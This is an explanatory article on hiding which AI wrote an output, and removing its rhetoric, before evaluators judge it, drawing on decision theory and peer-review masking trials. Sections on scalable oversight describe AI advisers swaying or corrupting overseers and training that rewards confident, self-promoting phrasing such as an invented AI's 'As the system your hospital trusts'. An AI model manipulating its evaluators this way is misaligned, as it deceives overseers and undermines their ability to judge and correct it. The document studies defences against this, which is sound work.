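# Masking sources and stripping rhetoric from AI outputs shown to evaluators

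## What evaluators are shown and what can be hidden from them

Masking the source of an AI output means hiding which system wrote it from the evaluator, whether a person or another AI model. Stripping the rhetoric can mean showing the evaluator a plain paraphrase in place of an urgent and emphatic original. Both are meant to keep the judgment from depending on things that have no bearing on the quality of the work. Some journals similarly send out manuscripts without the authors' names, and some orchestras audition players behind a screen.

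### Why people and models judge AI outputs

An evaluator is the person or model that judges an AI output. Anyone who uses an AI system eventually becomes one, for example when a programmer accepts or rejects generated code or a committee considers an AI's recommendation.

Developers also need evaluators to train their systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. In a common variant, another AI does the rating. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), human labels are expensive and machine labels can be brittle. Developers still use AI raters, partly because written principles can replace some continuous human judgment. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes this point about Constitutional AI, a 2022 training method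 in which a model gives feedback according to such principles.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that much of the research on supervising stronger systems uses the supervision to produce training signals of this sort. This makes any weakness in the evaluator more harmful, because raters who fall for a confident tone thousands of times teach the model to sound confident, whereas a user who falls for it makes one bad decision.

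Judging is hardest when the system knows more than the evaluator. Researchers then tend to call the evaluator an overseer and the general problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) repeats two definitions of the term. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Overseers can lack both time, the concern of the first definition, and ability, the concern of the second. *LLM Wardens* (2026) notes that people already struggle to keep up with both the volume and the complexity of AI output in settings where the AI outperforms its evaluator.

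A shortage of ability is harder to fix with money. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) starts from the concern that as tasks grow more complex, people may lose the ability to verify outputs efficiently, and so may be unable to tell whether a model is behaving as they intended. An online essay, *My understanding of the alignment problem*, uses "evaluation breakdown" for the point at which a model's behaviour becomes too sophisticated for its human or automated evaluator to understand fully. Researchers have proposed several ways of helping the evaluator, and the best known is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits* reported no documented case of a leading AI company using a protocol of this kind in production.

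### How reading can move or corrupt an evaluator

An evaluator who cannot check an answer directly usually has to rely on what the AI supplies. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) measured how much this can change people's judgments. They had 68 participants, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, mark factual claims about the disease as true or false. Each participant recorded an answer and then, in one arm of the study, spent three rounds with a single AI adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to argue for one of the two answers. The adviser's assigned answer was wrong about half the time.

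In 140 of these sessions, a participant who began with the right answer met an adviser arguing for the wrong one, and only 49.3% of those sessions ended with the participant still right. When the adviser argued for the right answer that the participant already held, 89.6% of 135 sessions ended right, so ordinary wavering explains some but not most of the loss. Advisers changed minds more often when they argued for the right answer, and 74.7% of the 83 sessions that paired such an adviser with a mistaken participant ended in the right answer. Over all 448 single-adviser sessions, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after three rounds of conversation with a well-informed AI. In another 448 sessions, with two AIs arguing opposite answers, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%.

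The experiment does not establish what changed the evaluators' judgments. The researchers compared one adviser with two, but did not compare an emphatic adviser with a plain one. The advisers had reference sources and cited them, so the evidence they selected may have mattered more than their manner. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may well argue better.

At worst, these participants lost a correct opinion about a virus. Some alignment researchers worry about a deeper change, in which something an overseer reads alters what the overseer is trying to do. Paul Christiano described an early version of this worry in *Universality and security amplification*, which considers a scheme where many copies of one careful person divide up a hard problem. He uses "attack" to mean a sequence of messages that makes one of these agents stop cooperating with whoever it is talking to, such as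 a clever argument that persuades a copy of himself to sabotage the joint work. Extra copies give no protection. A group can outvote a member who errs at random, but copies who read the same argument will all go wrong in the same way.

William Saunders explained the idea for a wider audience in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a post published by April 2018. He suggested that the attack might be a misleading philosophical argument, blackmail, or the human equivalent of an adversarial example (an input crafted to make a machine-learning system fail). It could arise by chance or by design, and the first overseer affected could pass it on to the others. Christiano's answer was to limit how much any one overseer reads.

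Wei Dai, who took part in these discussions, broadened the worry in two posts from around 2018, both listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* index page. Machine-learning systems tend to fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values and judgment to be more robust. An AI could then corrupt people without any bad intent, for instance by answering a sincere request with moral arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. An AI working for someone else could do it deliberately.

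These are arguments about what could happen, and the strong version is still a conjecture. Christiano wrote that he would be surprised if a brute-force search through simple, randomly generated messages turned up one that corrupts a careful overseer, but more complex messages troubled him. In a milder version, the overseer is not corrupted and all the AI's evidence is true, and may even have been checked, but the framing can still lead the overseer to the interpretation that the AI's strategy favours. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines this problem, which a filter for false statements would not catch.

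### The four restrictions

Each restriction adds a step between the AI and the evaluator, in which a person, a program or another model removes something from the AI's output and passes on the rest.

**Hiding the source.** The source is whoever produced an output. It can be a named person, a named AI system or an earlier copy of the evaluator, as when a model grades answers it wrote in another session. Hiding the source means removing the label that identifies it, so the evaluator reads the same words without being told who produced them.

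**Hiding the side.** An AI's side is the position that someone has assigned it to defend in an argument, or rewards it for defending. Rahman and colleagues' single adviser had a side, and so does each AI in a debate. Hiding the side means giving the evaluator the argument without the note of the assignment. The evaluator can usually still tell which conclusion the argument favours, but isn't told that the AI would have argued for that conclusion whether or not it was true.

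Masking is the common name for these two restrictions. It withholds a fact about the text and leaves the text alone.

Neutral rewriting aims to remove rhetoric, meaning features of wording and format that can sway an evaluator without adding evidence, such as emotional language, a confident tone, length and polish. A person or model restates the AI's output in one plain style, under instructions to keep the content. The evaluator never sees the AI's own words, and so depends on the rewriter's judgment of what is content and what is rhetoric.

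**Showing only standardised claims.** A standardised claim is a short statement in a fixed form that a reader can understand and check on its own. This method converts the whole output into one or more such statements. It removes anything that does not fit the form, including the order of the argument and the passages that connect its points.

An organiser can use these methods separately or together, for example by rewriting a text but keeping its label, or by removing the label from a list of standardised claims.

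### An invented example

The following case is invented, down to the drug and the trial. A hospital committee is deciding whether to adopt a new drug, and an AI system sends it this message:

> As the system your hospital trusts, I can say without doubt that this drug prevents strokes. Every week of delay costs lives.

The message is based on one trial. Strokes occurred in 2.0% of the patients who took the drug and 2.6% of those who did not, and the trial's paper states that the drug "may reduce" strokes. Serious bleeding, which the AI left out, occurred in 1.5% of the patients who took the drug and 1.0% of those who did not.

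For every thousand patients, the drug is associated with six fewer strokes and five more serious bleeds. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a typical stroke does compared with a typical bleed, and on which patients the hospital treats. A committee that knew both numbers could reasonably decide for or against the drug.

In this message, "As the system your hospital trusts" identifies the source and encourages the committee to defer to it. "Without doubt" sets the tone and also describes the strength of the evidence, going well beyond the authors' "may reduce". "This drug prevents strokes" is the central claim, and "prevents" is also stronger than the authors' wording. The sentence about delay applies emotional pressure, but it also makes the factual claim that people will die if the committee waits. The trial figures above count strokes and bleeds, not deaths.

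For the second row of the table, suppose also that the hospital had set up a debate and assigned this AI to argue for adoption.

| Restriction | What it removes | What the committee reads |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the source | The system's name, and the opening words "As the system your hospital trusts" | "I can say without doubt that this drug prevents strokes. Every week of delay costs lives." |
| Hide the side | The note that this AI had the task of arguing for adoption; no words of the message | The full message |
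| Rewrite in a neutral style | The appeal to trust, "without doubt", and the sentence about delay | "This drug prevents strokes." |
| Show only standardised claims | Everything except the central claim, which a fixed form now holds | "Patients who take this drug have fewer strokes than patients who do not." |

The first row stretches the definition of masking a little. Strict masking removes only the label, so the committee would still see the opening words. Those words also identify the source, so hiding it means removing them too.

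In the last two rows, another rewriter might make different choices, such as keeping "without doubt", arguing that it reports how strong the evidence is, or turning the sentence about delay into a flat claim that waiting leads to deaths. In both rows, the claim about strokes stays firmer than the trial's authors made it. They wrote "may reduce", but a rewriter who has only the message can't know that.

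None of the four versions contains the bleeding figure, because each restriction only removes something from the message or its label, and the figure was in neither. A form with a line for side effects would at least show the committee a blank. But to learn that the bleeding rate was 1.5% against 1.0%, or five extra bleeds per thousand patients, the committee would have to read the trial report or hear from someone who had.

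## When knowing less improves a judgment

Each of the four restrictions gives the evaluator less information. An ideal reasoner would not benefit from any of them, because free information never makes its decisions worse on average. A restriction can help only when a real evaluation breaks the assumptions behind that result, either because the evaluator gives some information the wrong weight or because the people and systems being evaluated behave differently depending on what the evaluator knows.

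### Why free information should not hurt

Suppose an evaluator must accept or reject an answer. Accepting a right answer earns one point, accepting a wrong one loses one, and rejecting scores nothing. The answer is equally likely to come from system A, which is right 90% of the time, or system B, which is right 40% of the time. Without a label identifying the system, the answer has a 65% chance of being right, so accepting it earns 0.3 points on average. With the label, the evaluator can accept A's answers, which earn 0.8 on average, and reject B's, which raises the overall average to 0.4.

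If B were right 60% of the time, the evaluator would accept both systems' answers and the label would not help. It would not hurt either, since an evaluator who sees a label can always ignore it. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) give this reason for the general rule that information never has negative value to someone who maximises expected utility. The rule applies on average: in the first version of the example, the evaluator rejects every right answer B produces but still does better overall.

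The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967, which Schwarz goes through step by step in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. Someone who chooses without the information picks the one option with the best average over everything they might have learned. Someone who learns first can pick the best option in each case, so their average can't be lower.

David Blackwell had proved a related and in one respect stronger theorem in 1951, about comparing two sources of evidence. If a person could produce the second kind of evidence by blurring the first, without knowing anything more about the truth, then the first is at least as good for every decision. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if one source is at least as good for every decision, the other must be a blurred version of it.

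Masking is a simple blurring, since anyone with the labelled text can delete the label. Neutral rewriting and standardising claims are also blurrings if the rewriter works only from the AI's output. A rewriter who knows the subject might add information, for instance by softening "prevents" to "may reduce" after reading the drug trial. Blackwell's theorem then no longer determines which version is better.

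The theorem applies to which side an adviser argues for as well as to who the adviser is. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the single adviser argued for a wrong answer about half the time, so its recommendation alone carried almost no information. An ideal reasoner who knew how the adviser's side was assigned would ignore the recommendation and weigh only the accompanying evidence. One who didn't know might reasonably take the recommendation as a sign of which answer a well-informed system rated more likely.

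Schwarz argues that Good's conclusion is false in general, because the proof needs more than a rational chooser. For example, learning must not change what the options are worth, as reading a plot summary does when it spoils a crime novel. In another of his cases, a predictor puts $1 in a black box if she expects a person to look out of the window before choosing a box, and $2 in a white box if she expects the person not to look. The other box stays empty. The person thinks the two predictions equally likely, so taking the white box without looking is worth $1 on average. Looking would be a sign that the predictor had expected it, so the person would then switch to the black box, which by present estimates is worth only 50 cents. Under causal decision theory, people should choose by what their acts would cause, so the person should refuse to look even though looking is free.

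Real evaluators rarely meet such predictors, but the case shows that even a perfect reasoner can benefit from not knowing something when someone else has acted on a forecast of what the reasoner will know. Giving a label the wrong weight is a different problem, which a better reasoner would not have.

### When the label gets the wrong weight

In *No Peeking* (2024), a defence of blind review, Ballantyne and Celniker ask how removing information could make reviewers more accurate. They consider a case where 95% of an author's past papers are good and the reviewer can tell good papers from bad less than 95% of the time. This reviewer would be more accurate trusting the track record than relying on a blind reading alone.

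The value of a source label depends on how well the evaluator can read the content, and a small invented model can quantify this. Suppose average quality varies across sources with a variance of 1, and each source's outputs vary around its average, also with a variance of 1. The evaluator reads an output's quality with random error of variance s, and all these quantities follow bell curves. Mean squared error, the average squared gap between the evaluator's estimate and the true quality, measures how good the judgment is.

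An evaluator who knows the source and its true average starts with an uncertainty (variance) of 1. If the error in the evaluator's own reading has variance s, the best estimate combines that reading with the source's average, giving the average a weight of s/(1 + s). The mean squared error of this estimate is also s/(1 + s). A masked evaluator starts with an uncertainty of 2, because the output could have come from any source, and ends with an error of 2s/(2 + s). A biased evaluator sees the label and uses it correctly but also shifts the final estimate up or down by b, which adds b² to the informed evaluator's error.

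Masking improves the judgment when b² is larger than the gap between the masked and informed errors, which means b must exceed s/√((1 + s)(2 + s)).

| Noise in reading the content (s) | Error, source known and used correctly | Error, source masked | Masking pays if b exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 0.73 |

The last column is in units of the standard deviation between sources, which is 1. An evaluator who reads content almost perfectly loses next to nothing by masking, so even a slight prejudice justifies it. At s = 4, the evaluator reads content poorly and gets much of their information from the label. Masking then raises the error by two-thirds, and it helps only if prejudice from the label shifts the estimate by nearly three-quarters of a standard deviation.

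This is a problem for scalable oversight, where s is large and an accurate record of the source is therefore most valuable.

The model treats b as fixed, as it might be if a reviewer disliked one company and marked down everything it made. A label can also cause a false belief about how good a source usually is. Suppose the evaluator overestimates a source's average by d. This raises the estimate by only d × s/(1 + s), because the evaluator's own reading corrects the rest, so the shift is small when the content is easy to judge and large when it is hard. Masking helps when d exceeds 0.72 at s = 0.1, 0.82 at s = 1 and 0.91 at s = 4. A false belief therefore has to be large before masking helps, whatever the noise, while a modest fixed dislike justifies masking wherever the evaluator reads well.

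Ballantyne and Celniker think false beliefs about sources are hard to avoid. A scholar's published record leaves out rejected papers, so it makes the scholar look better than the full record would. People change topics and collaborators, and some stop working as hard after promotion. An evaluator may also have a good record to go on without knowing that it is good. Ballantyne and Celniker conclude that reviewers can never tell when a track record is a proper basis for judging a new manuscript, and that journals should treat it as irrelevant. *Blinded Versus Unblinded Review*, a field study of conference submissions, supports the milder claim that its reviewers' preferences did not rest on well-calibrated beliefs about authors.

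The argument is weaker for AI systems. A developer can run a model on thousands of questions with known answers and record every failure, which removes the problem of the missing rejections. But people could usually check the answers to those questions anyway, and a system that does well on them may do worse on problems its evaluators can't check. The developer may also replace the system and keep the same name, in which case the old record may not apply.

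### When those judged respond to what the evaluator knows

The discussion so far has assumed that the quality of the work is fixed before the evaluator sees it. The best-known economic model of blind review, from Taylor and Yildirim's *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation* (2011), drops this assumption. In the model, an agent produces a project, and an evaluator who sees only an imperfect signal of its quality decides whether to accept it. Before the agent starts work, the evaluator chooses between informed review, which reveals the agent's ability, and blind review, which hides it. The evaluator can't promise in advance what standard the project will have to meet.

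That last assumption causes the problem. By the time a project arrives, the agent's effort is in the past, so the evaluator asks only whether the project is likely to be good. A project from an able agent probably is, so a weak signal is enough, while a project from a less able agent needs a strong one. The evaluator would like to hold able agents to a higher standard to keep them working, but would abandon that standard on seeing a project that is probably good. Taylor and Yildirim find that informed review is too lenient towards high-ability agents and too strict with low-ability ones, compared with the ideal rule.

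The invented model above shows how this weakens incentives. In this example, s is 1 and the evaluator accepts anything whose expected quality is above the overall average. A strong source's work averages one unit above that average, and a weak source's work averages one unit below it. An evaluator who knows the source accepts the strong source's work on any reading above −1 and the weak source's on any reading above +1. A masked evaluator accepts any reading above 0. Each source then improves its work by half a unit while the evaluator's standards stay the same.

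| Source and type of review | Chance of acceptance before improving | Chance after improving by half a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Strong source, informed | 92% | 96% |
| Strong source, masked | 76% | 86% |
| Weak source, informed | 8% | 14% |
| Weak source, masked | 24% | 36% |

Masking roughly doubles the gain in acceptance that either source gets from the same improvement. The strong source can no longer rely on its reputation, and the weak one has a realistic chance. But the evaluator rejects more of the strong source's work and accepts more of the weak source's. A full model must also include a step the table omits, in which an evaluator who expects the extra effort adjusts the standards.

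Blind review in effect commits the evaluator not to be lenient towards particular agents, because the evaluator can't identify them. Without it, the evaluator couldn't make that promise. Taylor and Yildirim conclude that blind review often gives better incentives but discards information that helps in choosing projects. The evaluator prefers blind review when most agents are able, when acceptance is worth a lot to the agent, or when the signal of quality is precise.

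*First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts* (Droege, 2019) gives a simple explanation for two of these conditions in its summary of the model. If most agents are able, weeding out bad projects matters less than keeping everyone working. If the signal is precise, knowing the agent's ability adds little. If the signal is imprecise, informed review is better because the evaluator badly needs to know who produced the work, even though informed standards are then at their most uneven. So the model again favours showing the source to an overseer who can barely follow the content.

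Taylor and Yildirim's evaluator has no prejudice. Droege models an orchestra that chooses between a blind audition and one with a CV, where the evaluator values a woman's performance less than an equally good man's. When the bias is strong and the evaluator knows who is playing, able men make little effort because they expect the job anyway, and able women make little effort because it would raise their chances too little to be worth it. In a blind audition, only able players enter and all of them work hard, so the evaluator prefers it even by their own biased preferences. When the bias is weak, the evaluator does better with the CVs.

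Some of this depends on how Droege's model sets wages. The wage equals what the evaluator expects a substitute player to be worth, which falls as the bias grows. The lower pay helps keep weak players away from the blind audition, and an orchestra whose wages did not depend on its prejudices might attract them. In an extension where low effort sometimes produces a good performance, the blind audition can fail to keep out weak players, and a strongly biased evaluator may no longer gain from it.

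Knowing less can also change who applies for a job. *Ignorance Is Bliss* (2023) models a firm that cannot see managers' ability when it hires them, and finds that less precise information inside the firm can attract better managers on average. But more precise information improves the firm's investment decisions, so it can raise or lower the firm's value.

### Whether the incentive carries over to AI training

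The people in these models choose how hard to work because they want to be accepted. A similar effect can appear in an AI trained on an evaluator's verdicts, even if the AI wants nothing, because a change in what earns good verdicts changes the system over time. The incentive argument therefore has some force for AI, but several of its assumptions fit badly. The reasoning below comes from those assumptions rather than from training experiments.

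A hospital committee that hides the name of a finished system may remove its own bias, but the system won't answer more carefully as a result. Masking can influence only later versions, and only if the developer trains them on verdicts like the committee's.

In Taylor and Yildirim's model, blind review matters because agents differ in ability and the evaluator could tell them apart. In much AI training, a rater compares two answers from the same model, so any shift caused by the model's name applies equally to both, and masking the name changes nothing. Masking matters when one pool mixes answers from several models, or from people and models, or when the evaluator grades answers one at a time against a fixed standard. With a fixed standard, a trusted name could have the effect shown in the table's first row. If nearly every answer passes, the grades give training little information for distinguishing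 careful answers from careless ones.

The economic model also assumes that agents prefer to avoid effort, which is why an able agent works less hard when a lower standard is enough. An AI has no comparable reason to work less hard if its developer doesn't penalize longer reasoning. A lenient evaluator then weakens the pressure to improve without creating pressure to get worse, unless the developer adds a penalty for long or expensive answers.

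If the developer's software attaches the system's name to an output, the AI can't alter the name, so training can't teach the AI to exploit it. But the AI can write a phrase such as "As the system your hospital trusts" itself, and if evaluators reward such phrases, training will produce more of them. Hiding the source from evaluators, including these phrases, removes that reward.

What training rewards instead depends on what the evaluator can still see. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) models the general problem. An agent divides its effort among several actions, the evaluator sees only some features that those actions affect, and the agent chooses whatever mix gives the highest score. The paper shows when a scoring rule can lead the agent to the mix the evaluator wants, and gives an efficient method for finding such a rule when one exists. For some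 mixes, no such rule exists.

Without the source label, the evaluator scores only the remaining text. A competent evaluator would reward better evidence and reasoning, so masking would push the AI towards them. An evaluator who can't follow the argument will still respond to a confident tone or length, which training may increase more easily than correctness. For that evaluator, masking removes useful information about the source and may make the AI more persuasive.

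## Trials of hiding authors' names in peer review

Journals and conferences have argued for decades about whether reviewers should see who wrote a manuscript, and several have run experiments to measure the effect. In single-blind review, reviewers see the authors' names but authors don't see the reviewers' names. Double-blind review hides the authors' names too. Hiding them is a form of masking, and these experiments are among the most direct tests of it.

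Comparing a journal before and after it starts hiding authors' names is not enough to show that the policy caused any change. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) gives the example of the journal *Behavioral Ecology*, which moved to double-blind review in 2001. One group of researchers found more papers with female first authors after the switch and credited the new policy, but another group then found a similar rise at comparable journals that had not switched. A trial avoids this problem by running both kinds of review at the same time and randomly assigning papers or reviewers to each.

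### Fame and prestigious institutions

For the 2017 meeting of WSDM, an annual conference on web search and data mining, Tomkins and colleagues randomly split the reviewers into two equal groups. One group saw authors' names and affiliations in the conference software, and the other did not. The manuscripts themselves carried no names. The software assigned each paper to two reviewers from each group. The trial ended with 500 papers, 453 of which had all four reviews.

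The researchers then estimated how much a famous or well-placed author raised the odds that a single-blind reviewer would recommend acceptance, where the odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. To compare papers of similar quality, they used the average rating from each paper's masked reviewers. They counted an author as famous if that person had at least three earlier WSDM papers and at least 100 publications in a standard computer-science bibliography. A famous author multiplied the odds by 1.63, an author at a top-50 university by 1.58, and an author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10. In the fitted model, a paper of average quality with none of these advantages had about a 14% chance of a favourable single-blind recommendation. A famous author raised that to about 21%, and an author at one of the four companies raised it to about 25%.

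These figures may be too high. Reviewers bid for papers before the software assigned them, and those who saw names bid for fewer papers, 19.9 on average against 24.9, and tended to favour papers from top universities and companies. Reviewers in the two groups may therefore have been assigned the same paper for different reasons. Uchida (2025) makes this criticism of the design in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*

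The measure of quality was also rough, because the scores that two masked reviewers gave the same paper correlated at only 0.38. If famous authors do write better papers, a rough measure captures only part of the difference, and the rest is counted as an effect of fame. Tomkins and colleagues note that the estimated effect could also be too low, because the single-blind reviewers read manuscripts without names on them and may have thought about the authors less than they normally would.

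If every reviewer gets the same manuscript, a trial doesn't need to measure its quality. Okike and colleagues wrote a fake orthopaedics paper, listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors, and had a journal send it to 256 reviewers. Of the 119 who completed a review, those who saw the names were significantly more favourable. By the conversion Tomkins and colleagues use to compare studies, seeing the names roughly tripled the odds of a good verdict. But the trial used only one manuscript, and few submissions have authors as eminent as these.

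In 1982, Peters and Ceci took 12 papers by psychologists at prestigious departments, replaced the authors with invented people at invented or obscure institutions, and resubmitted the papers to the journals that had already published them. The journals caught three of the resubmissions and rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the original names, so nobody knows how many of those would also have been rejected. A machine-learning conference later had two committees separately review some of its submissions, and estimated that only 38% to 64% of its accepted papers would be accepted again.

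Masking does not always help authors with less prestige. Largent and Snodgrass (2016), in *Blind Peer Review by Academic Journals*, describe an experiment that Rebecca Blank ran at the *American Economic Review*, where every other submission over two years went to double-blind review. Masking made little difference for authors at top departments, colleges, or low-ranked universities. Authors at institutions ranked in between did worse under masking, with acceptance rates more than seven percentage points lower in some groups.

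In another surprising result, from a trial at a paediatrics journal, masked reviewers gave better scores to papers whose senior authors had published more, while reviewers who saw the names did not. The investigators took this to mean that masked reviewers were recognising better work and that bias had distorted the other reviewers' judgment. The trial covered only 57 manuscripts, so the finding could easily be due to chance.

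### Whose scores change

At the journal *Functional Ecology*, hiding authors' names mostly removed an advantage that authors had when reviewers knew who they were. The journal required all authors to submit anonymised papers, then added a title page with the authors' details to a random half of them. Between 2019 and 2022 it received 3,739 submissions and sent 1,432 to reviewers. According to *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (2022), masked papers received lower ratings on average and fewer invitations to revise or resubmit than papers with the title page.

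Papers whose first authors lived in countries with higher human development (a United Nations index of income, education and life expectancy) or better English did much better than the rest when reviewers saw names, but the two groups had similar results when reviewers did not. Masking did not change the gap between men and women in either the reviewers' ratings or the editors' decisions.

Charles Fox and his two co-authors ran the trial while they were editors of the journal, and published it there. In *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review* (PLOS Blogs), Hilda Bastian lists this among several reasons for caution. She could find no protocol or preregistration, which would have shown which analyses the team planned in advance. The trial was planned for two years but lasted three, and she found no explanation. The main outcome covers only the first decision after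 review, and it counts "rejected, but you may submit a new version" as a success alongside an invitation to revise. One of the results on prestige is statistically significant only when those two decisions are combined.

Bastian also found that the editors had been more likely to send papers out for review when the authors came from highly developed or English-speaking countries. Hiding names from reviewers doesn't affect this preference, because editors make that decision before reviewers see the paper. She still thinks masking probably reduced prestige bias at this journal, but is unsure by how much.

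In *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds three-year trial*, the journal's publisher, the British Ecological Society, announced that it would make double-blind review compulsory. A voluntary scheme would probably do less, because the authors whose names help them most are the least likely to hide them. *The role of author identities in peer review* (Shah, 2023) reviews earlier work on one physics publisher's journals that let authors choose. Authors requested masking for 22% of papers, and the most prestigious authors requested it less often. The option raised the acceptance rate for low-prestige authors by 5.6%. Where masking is optional, a missing name also gives the reviewer a reason to suspect that the author isn't famous.

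The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, tested masking on grant applications because a 2011 study had found that Black scientists were 55% as likely as White scientists to win its funding. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment, which used 1,200 applications that NIH had already reviewed in 2014 and 2015. Black scientists had led 400 of these. Another 400 were led by White scientists and matched the first group on original scores and on features such as field, career stage and institutional funding. The last 400 were a random sample of applications led by White scientists. A contractor's staff removed names, institutions and other identifying details, which took two to eight hours per application, plus two to four hours for checking. Three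 new reviewers scored each original and three others scored its redacted version, on a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

| Applications led by | Average score, original | Average score, redacted | Change (a rise is worse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black scientists | 4.13 | 4.17 | +0.04 |
| White scientists, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 | +0.16 |
| White scientists, random sample | 3.76 | 4.01 | +0.25 |

Redaction cut the gap by about half in both comparisons, mainly because White scientists' scores got worse, while Black scientists' scores hardly changed. But the preregistered test of whether redaction affected Black scientists and their matched White counterparts differently was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). A secondary analysis with the random sample was significant. Nakamura and colleagues give more weight to the similar pattern in the two comparisons than to which one was significant.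 That is reasonable, but the test they had chosen for the main result did not confirm it.

They offer two explanations for the drop in White scientists' scores. One is a halo effect, where a good general impression of a person or institution raises the ratings of everything attached to it. The other is that redaction damaged the applications. Applicants had expected reviewers to know who they were, and a leader in some technique might have relied on their name instead of describing the method in detail. NIH also tells its reviewers to score the investigators and their environment, so some of what the contractor removed was relevant by NIH's own criteria. If the damage explains the drop, the drop should fade once applicants learn to write for masked reviewers, whereas a drop caused by losing a halo should last. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, because nobody rewrote an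 application.

Another group of researchers changed only the applicants' names on the applications, using names that reviewers would associate with White or Black Americans. They reported little or no race or gender bias in the initial scores. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* objects that they did not check systematically whether reviewers had guessed the purpose of the study. Still, their result fits one reading of the NIH experiment, that established scientists benefit from their reputations and institutions, and that White scientists are more often established.

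Lowering one group's scores can help the other group when both compete for a limited budget. At a journal that accepts everything above a fixed standard, it only leads to more rejections. *Blinding peer review* (Taffe, 2021) reports that NIH funds roughly 11,000 of about 55,000 applications a year. Because those applications compete for limited money, a worse score for some applicants can mean a grant for others.

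### Mixed results on gender, and a lot of noise

Results on gender are the least consistent. At WSDM, having a female author multiplied the odds of a favourable single-blind review by 0.78, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Tomkins and colleagues pooled this estimate with earlier studies and found a significant disadvantage for women overall, though some of those studies were not experiments. Uchida found no significant effect of masking on the gender gap.

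*Blinded Versus Unblinded Review*, by Timothy Pleskac and three colleagues, compared reviews with and without authors' names for 530 submissions to a Society for Judgment and Decision Making conference. The study randomly assigned half of its more than 100 reviewers to see names, and each submission received at least three reviews of each kind. Male first authors received slightly higher ratings in both conditions, and their advantage was larger when names were hidden. But submissions with a higher proportion of men among the co-authors received lower ratings when names were hidden than when they were shown. A single prejudice would not easily explain both results.

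Single-blind reviewers also favoured submissions with more senior co-authors and those whose first author was a PhD student or research scientist. Relative to double-blind reviewers, they rated submissions with Asian first authors lower than those with White first authors. The supplement, *Single- vs. double-blind review*, reports that the team had not planned to analyse race and added it when the journal's reviewers suggested it. After correction for the number of comparisons, the differences between the two systems on gender, senior co-authors and first authors' race are no longer statistically significant. Pleskac and colleagues reply that their approach needs no such correction because it estimates the size of each effect rather than testing whether it is zero. Still, the effects are small, and a second trial might not find the same ones.

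Disagreement between reviewers was much larger. Both systems were moderately reliable, and only 40% of the top-rated submissions under one were also top-rated under the other. Names explain some of this, but two panels of reviewers would often disagree even under the same rules. If "top-rated" means the 108 submissions the conference could accept as talks, two unrelated rankings would share about 20% of them, and rankings with a correlation of roughly 0.43 would share 40%. Pleskac told INFORMS, in *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), that the noise was the team's biggest surprise. He suggested that a conference could pick the best group of submissions and then choose among them by lottery.

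Adding reviewers to an evaluation reduces noise in a way that hiding names can't. Tomkins and colleagues calculated that the average rating from two masked reviewers at WSDM had a correlation of 0.50 with a paper's underlying quality, and that four reviewers would raise it to 0.63 and six to 0.71.

### How often reviewers recognise the authors

Masking works only to the extent that readers cannot recognise the source from the text once the label is removed. When they can, this is called leakage. In academic papers, the clues include the topic, the data, the equipment, and self-citations. Reviewers may also have already read the paper online.

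| Where | What reviewers reported or achieved | Account |
|---|---|---|
| *BMJ*, 1998 | 42% identified the authors correctly | PLOS Blogs |
| *Functional Ecology*, first two years | 53% of masked reviewers guessed whose work it was | PLOS Blogs |
| NIH, redacted applications | 22% of reviews named the applicant or research group correctly, 6% named the wrong one and 72% made no guess | Nakamura and colleagues |
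| Three computer-science conferences | 14% to 30% of reviews offered a guess, and 72% to 85% of those got at least one author right | Shah |
| ITCS 2023, a theoretical computer-science conference | In 451 reviews, 24% of reviewers said that they knew the authors, 19% that they had a reasonable guess and 56% that they had no idea | Shah |

The rows measure different things. Reviewers who say they have a guess may be wrong, and some may leave the question blank despite having a good idea of who wrote the paper. The figures for the three conferences imply that between a tenth and a quarter of all reviews named an author correctly.

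Preprints, early versions that authors post publicly, make leakage worse. A little over half the papers submitted to NeurIPS 2019, a large machine-learning conference, were already on a preprint server, and 21% of those had been seen by at least one reviewer. In another study that Shah cites, more than a third of the reviewers at two leading conferences searched online for papers they had been assigned. Hill and Provost's software identified authors from a paper's citations with 40% to 50% accuracy, and with 80% accuracy when the author had at least 100 earlier papers. A similar problem arises with AI systems, whose writing may have recognisable habits.

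Masking also fails more often for some authors and reviewers than for others. In the NIH experiment, reviewers correctly named the applicant or group in 27% of reviews of redacted applications from the random White sample and 19% of those from Black scientists. A study of seven biomedical journals found that masking failed more often with reviewers who had more research experience. Masking therefore tends to fail when the author is well known and the reviewer knows the field well. It still hides lesser-known authors, but that is less useful if the aim is to stop reviewers from favouring famous ones.

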